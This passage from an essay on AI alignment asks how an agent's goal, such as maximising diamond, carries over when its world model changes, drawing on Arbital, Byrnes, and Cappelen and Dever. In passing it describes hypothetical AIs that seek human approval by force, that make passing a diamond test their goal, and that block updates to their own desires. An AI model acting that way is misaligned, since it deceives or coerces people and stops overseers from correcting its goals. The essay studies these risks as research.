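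But the first samples were both carbon and ordinary carbon, so pointing at them didn't determine which was meant. Yudkowsky's definition settles this by allowing any number of neutrons, but he wrote it long after physicists had discovered neutrons. Programmers in 1900 couldn't have included that clause. Unless something else about their purpose settled whether carbon-14 counted, they had no intended answer that training could have given the agent.

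A procedural account keeps the old test. If the test counts type-6 entries, it finds none in the new model, so even ordinary diamonds no longer count. Arbital suggests a more flexible procedure, a program that searches each new model for whatever fits a general description of carbon. One such description covers things that are made of six each of three kinds of smaller thing, evidently electrons, protons and neutrons, and that bond to four similar things in a tetrahedral structure. Carbon-14 has eight neutrons, so this search excludes it, though it meets Yudkowsky's definition. A looser search for anything with four similar neighbours in a tetrahedral structure would include carbon-14 diamond, but also silicon crystals. Each search determines what counts as diamond, but the procedural account doesn't explain which search continues the original goal.

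A conceptual-role theorist has to decide which of the old connections must survive. In the old physics, diamond is hard, all carbon atoms weigh the same, and nothing can break them up. Carbon-14 diamond is still hard, but it violates the other two conditions. Ordinary diamond also violates the last one, since physicists can split carbon nuclei. If every old connection had to survive, nothing would be diamond. Horwich's proposal, which counts whatever basic disposition explains the others, is more promising. Carbon-14 diamond would count if the agent's use of "diamond" depended mainly on structure, but not if it depended on permanence, because half of any quantity of carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years.

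This decay could also matter without affecting what the goal is about. Yudkowsky's measure counts an atom only while it is carbon and has four carbon neighbours. In pure carbon-14 diamond, an atom stops counting when it or any of its four neighbours decays, which takes roughly 1,650 years on average. An agent could therefore accept carbon-14 diamond as diamond and still have good reason to make ordinary diamond instead.

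Arbital compares the choice about carbon-14 to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Chimpanzees have some of the parts and abilities that make up a human mind but lack others, such as recursive language. If "person" marks the beings we care about, deciding whether it covers chimpanzees involves deciding how much to care about them. Extending a goal to a borderline case is likewise partly a decision about values, so a theory of content can leave some of these cases open without being defective.

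The agent could ask its programmers to decide. Arbital warns that the agent would first have to find them in its new model, and that the same problem would recur if its concept of a programmer also depended on carbon atoms. A commenter on the article replies that whatever mechanism first learned what a programmer is could learn it again under the new physics. The commenter attributes the problem to a toy example in which somebody specifies a world model by hand and defines diamond within it.

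The commenter's objection is persuasive for neural networks, which learn their concepts and can revise them as they learn more. But the state that directs behaviour has to change along with the concepts. In the maze-solving network, later layers used certain channels to locate the cheese. If further training moved this information to other channels without changing the later layers, the mouse might stop going to the cheese even though the network still represented the cheese's location.

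### Stopping the updates or letting them continue

Designers might therefore want the goal to keep changing as the system learns, but Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that this is risky too. He considers a hypothetical future AI with two learning algorithms, one that updates its world model from observations and another that updates its desires from rewards. The second makes the desires match the reward function ever more closely, including the function's mistakes. If part of the reward comes from human approval, the system may learn to obtain approval by force.

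Engineers could turn off the second algorithm once the desires seem right, but then the result depends on what the system happened to learn first. Its concepts would also keep changing, because a concept is a loose bundle of associations that new knowledge rearranges. Byrnes expects this to be the more serious problem. People judge whether a strange new way of life counts as human flourishing by consulting their own reactions to it, so the concept seems to extend easily to new cases. A system without similar reactions has only the old associations, some of which may favour the new way of life while others count against it.

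The diamond maximiser could fail in two ways. If engineers fixed its desires before it learned nuclear physics, it might have no preferences about anything in the new model. If they kept rewarding it according to a machine that tests for diamond, its goal might become passing the machine's test. Byrnes sees some promise in selectively pausing updates to the system's desires. He thinks human compassion works this way, with people learning it mainly in the presence of others and not unlearning it when those others are absent. But he offers no general solution.

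An AI might also prevent the updates itself, which Byrnes compares to avoiding cigarettes so as not to become addicted. Designers would welcome this behaviour if the system already had the intended goal, but if it had a similar but different goal, the same behaviour would stop them from correcting that goal.

Cappelen and Dever describe a change of goal that looks more like an improvement. A bank trains a program to predict which borrowers won't repay their loans. The programmer then starts to penalise each mistake by how much money it loses. The program now makes more mistakes about who will repay, but the bank's profits rise. The program has become less accurate if its "no" still means "this borrower won't repay", but perhaps not if "no" now means "this loan is likely to prove costly".

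Next, the programmer rewards the program according to the bank's overall finances, and nobody can say any longer what it looks for in an application. Cappelen and Dever argue that "loans that will improve the bank's finances" doesn't answer the question. If a human adviser said this was what he looked for, we would suspect him of hiding his method. Improving the bank's finances is his reason for looking for some feature of the applications, but we still don't know what that feature is.

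In another of Cappelen and Dever's examples, a cancer detector keeps adjusting its categories after training. It might become better than its trainers at recognising cancer. If "cancer" turns out to lump together different diseases, it might start tracking a medically more useful category. Or it might drift towards a meaningless feature of blood chemistry. In all three cases, its outputs come to differ from the labels it trained on, so a mismatch alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that many questions about whether such a system still refers to the same thing have no answer yet, and will get one only when people settle how to interpret these systems.

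To call a change a failure, we need a standard that hasn't changed with the system. For the cancer detector, this could be the purpose people built it for. The new category would serve them better if they wanted to choose treatments, but it would ruin the comparison if they wanted to compare this year's cancer rates with last year's. Teaching a system the reason for its goal may therefore give it a better guide to revising its categories, but the system has to retain that reason through later learning too.

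### Evidence from current models

Today's language models don't test the thought experiment well because they learn in nearly the opposite order. They read about protons, isotopes and quantum fields before fine-tuning gives them most of whatever goals they have as assistants.

Byrnes considers the objection that language models can already judge whether a bizarre science-fiction scenario counts as human flourishing. He replies that such scenarios aren't really new to them, since the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A commenter disagrees, pointing out that Claude models can reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions from their training text and from training on Anthropic's constitution. The commenter also thinks that people learn much of their morality from culture, and that a model could do the same. Both may be right, because a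 model could have read many such stories and handle unfamiliar ones well, and we still wouldn't know what it would do after its own concepts changed.

*Agent-ValueBench* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. In each of its 4,335 tasks, an AI agent has to act on one value at the expense of another. In a comparison of four models, the same model showed strikingly different values when it answered multiple-choice questions and when it acted as an agent on matching items. A model's description of how it would extend its goal to new cases may therefore not predict what it does. But the comparison didn't change any model's picture of the world.

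Researchers could run a more direct test with an invented mineral. They would train two copies of a model to collect the mineral in a simulated world, giving one copy documents that say people want it for its hardness and the other documents that say people want it for its weight. Later documents would report that the mineral is really two substances, equally hard but different in weight. Both copies would then choose which substance to collect. If the copy that learned about hardness collected both and the other collected only the substance with the right weight, the stated reasons would have helped preserve the goal in the new world model. If both copies collected whatever most resembled their earlier samples, the reasons would have made little difference.
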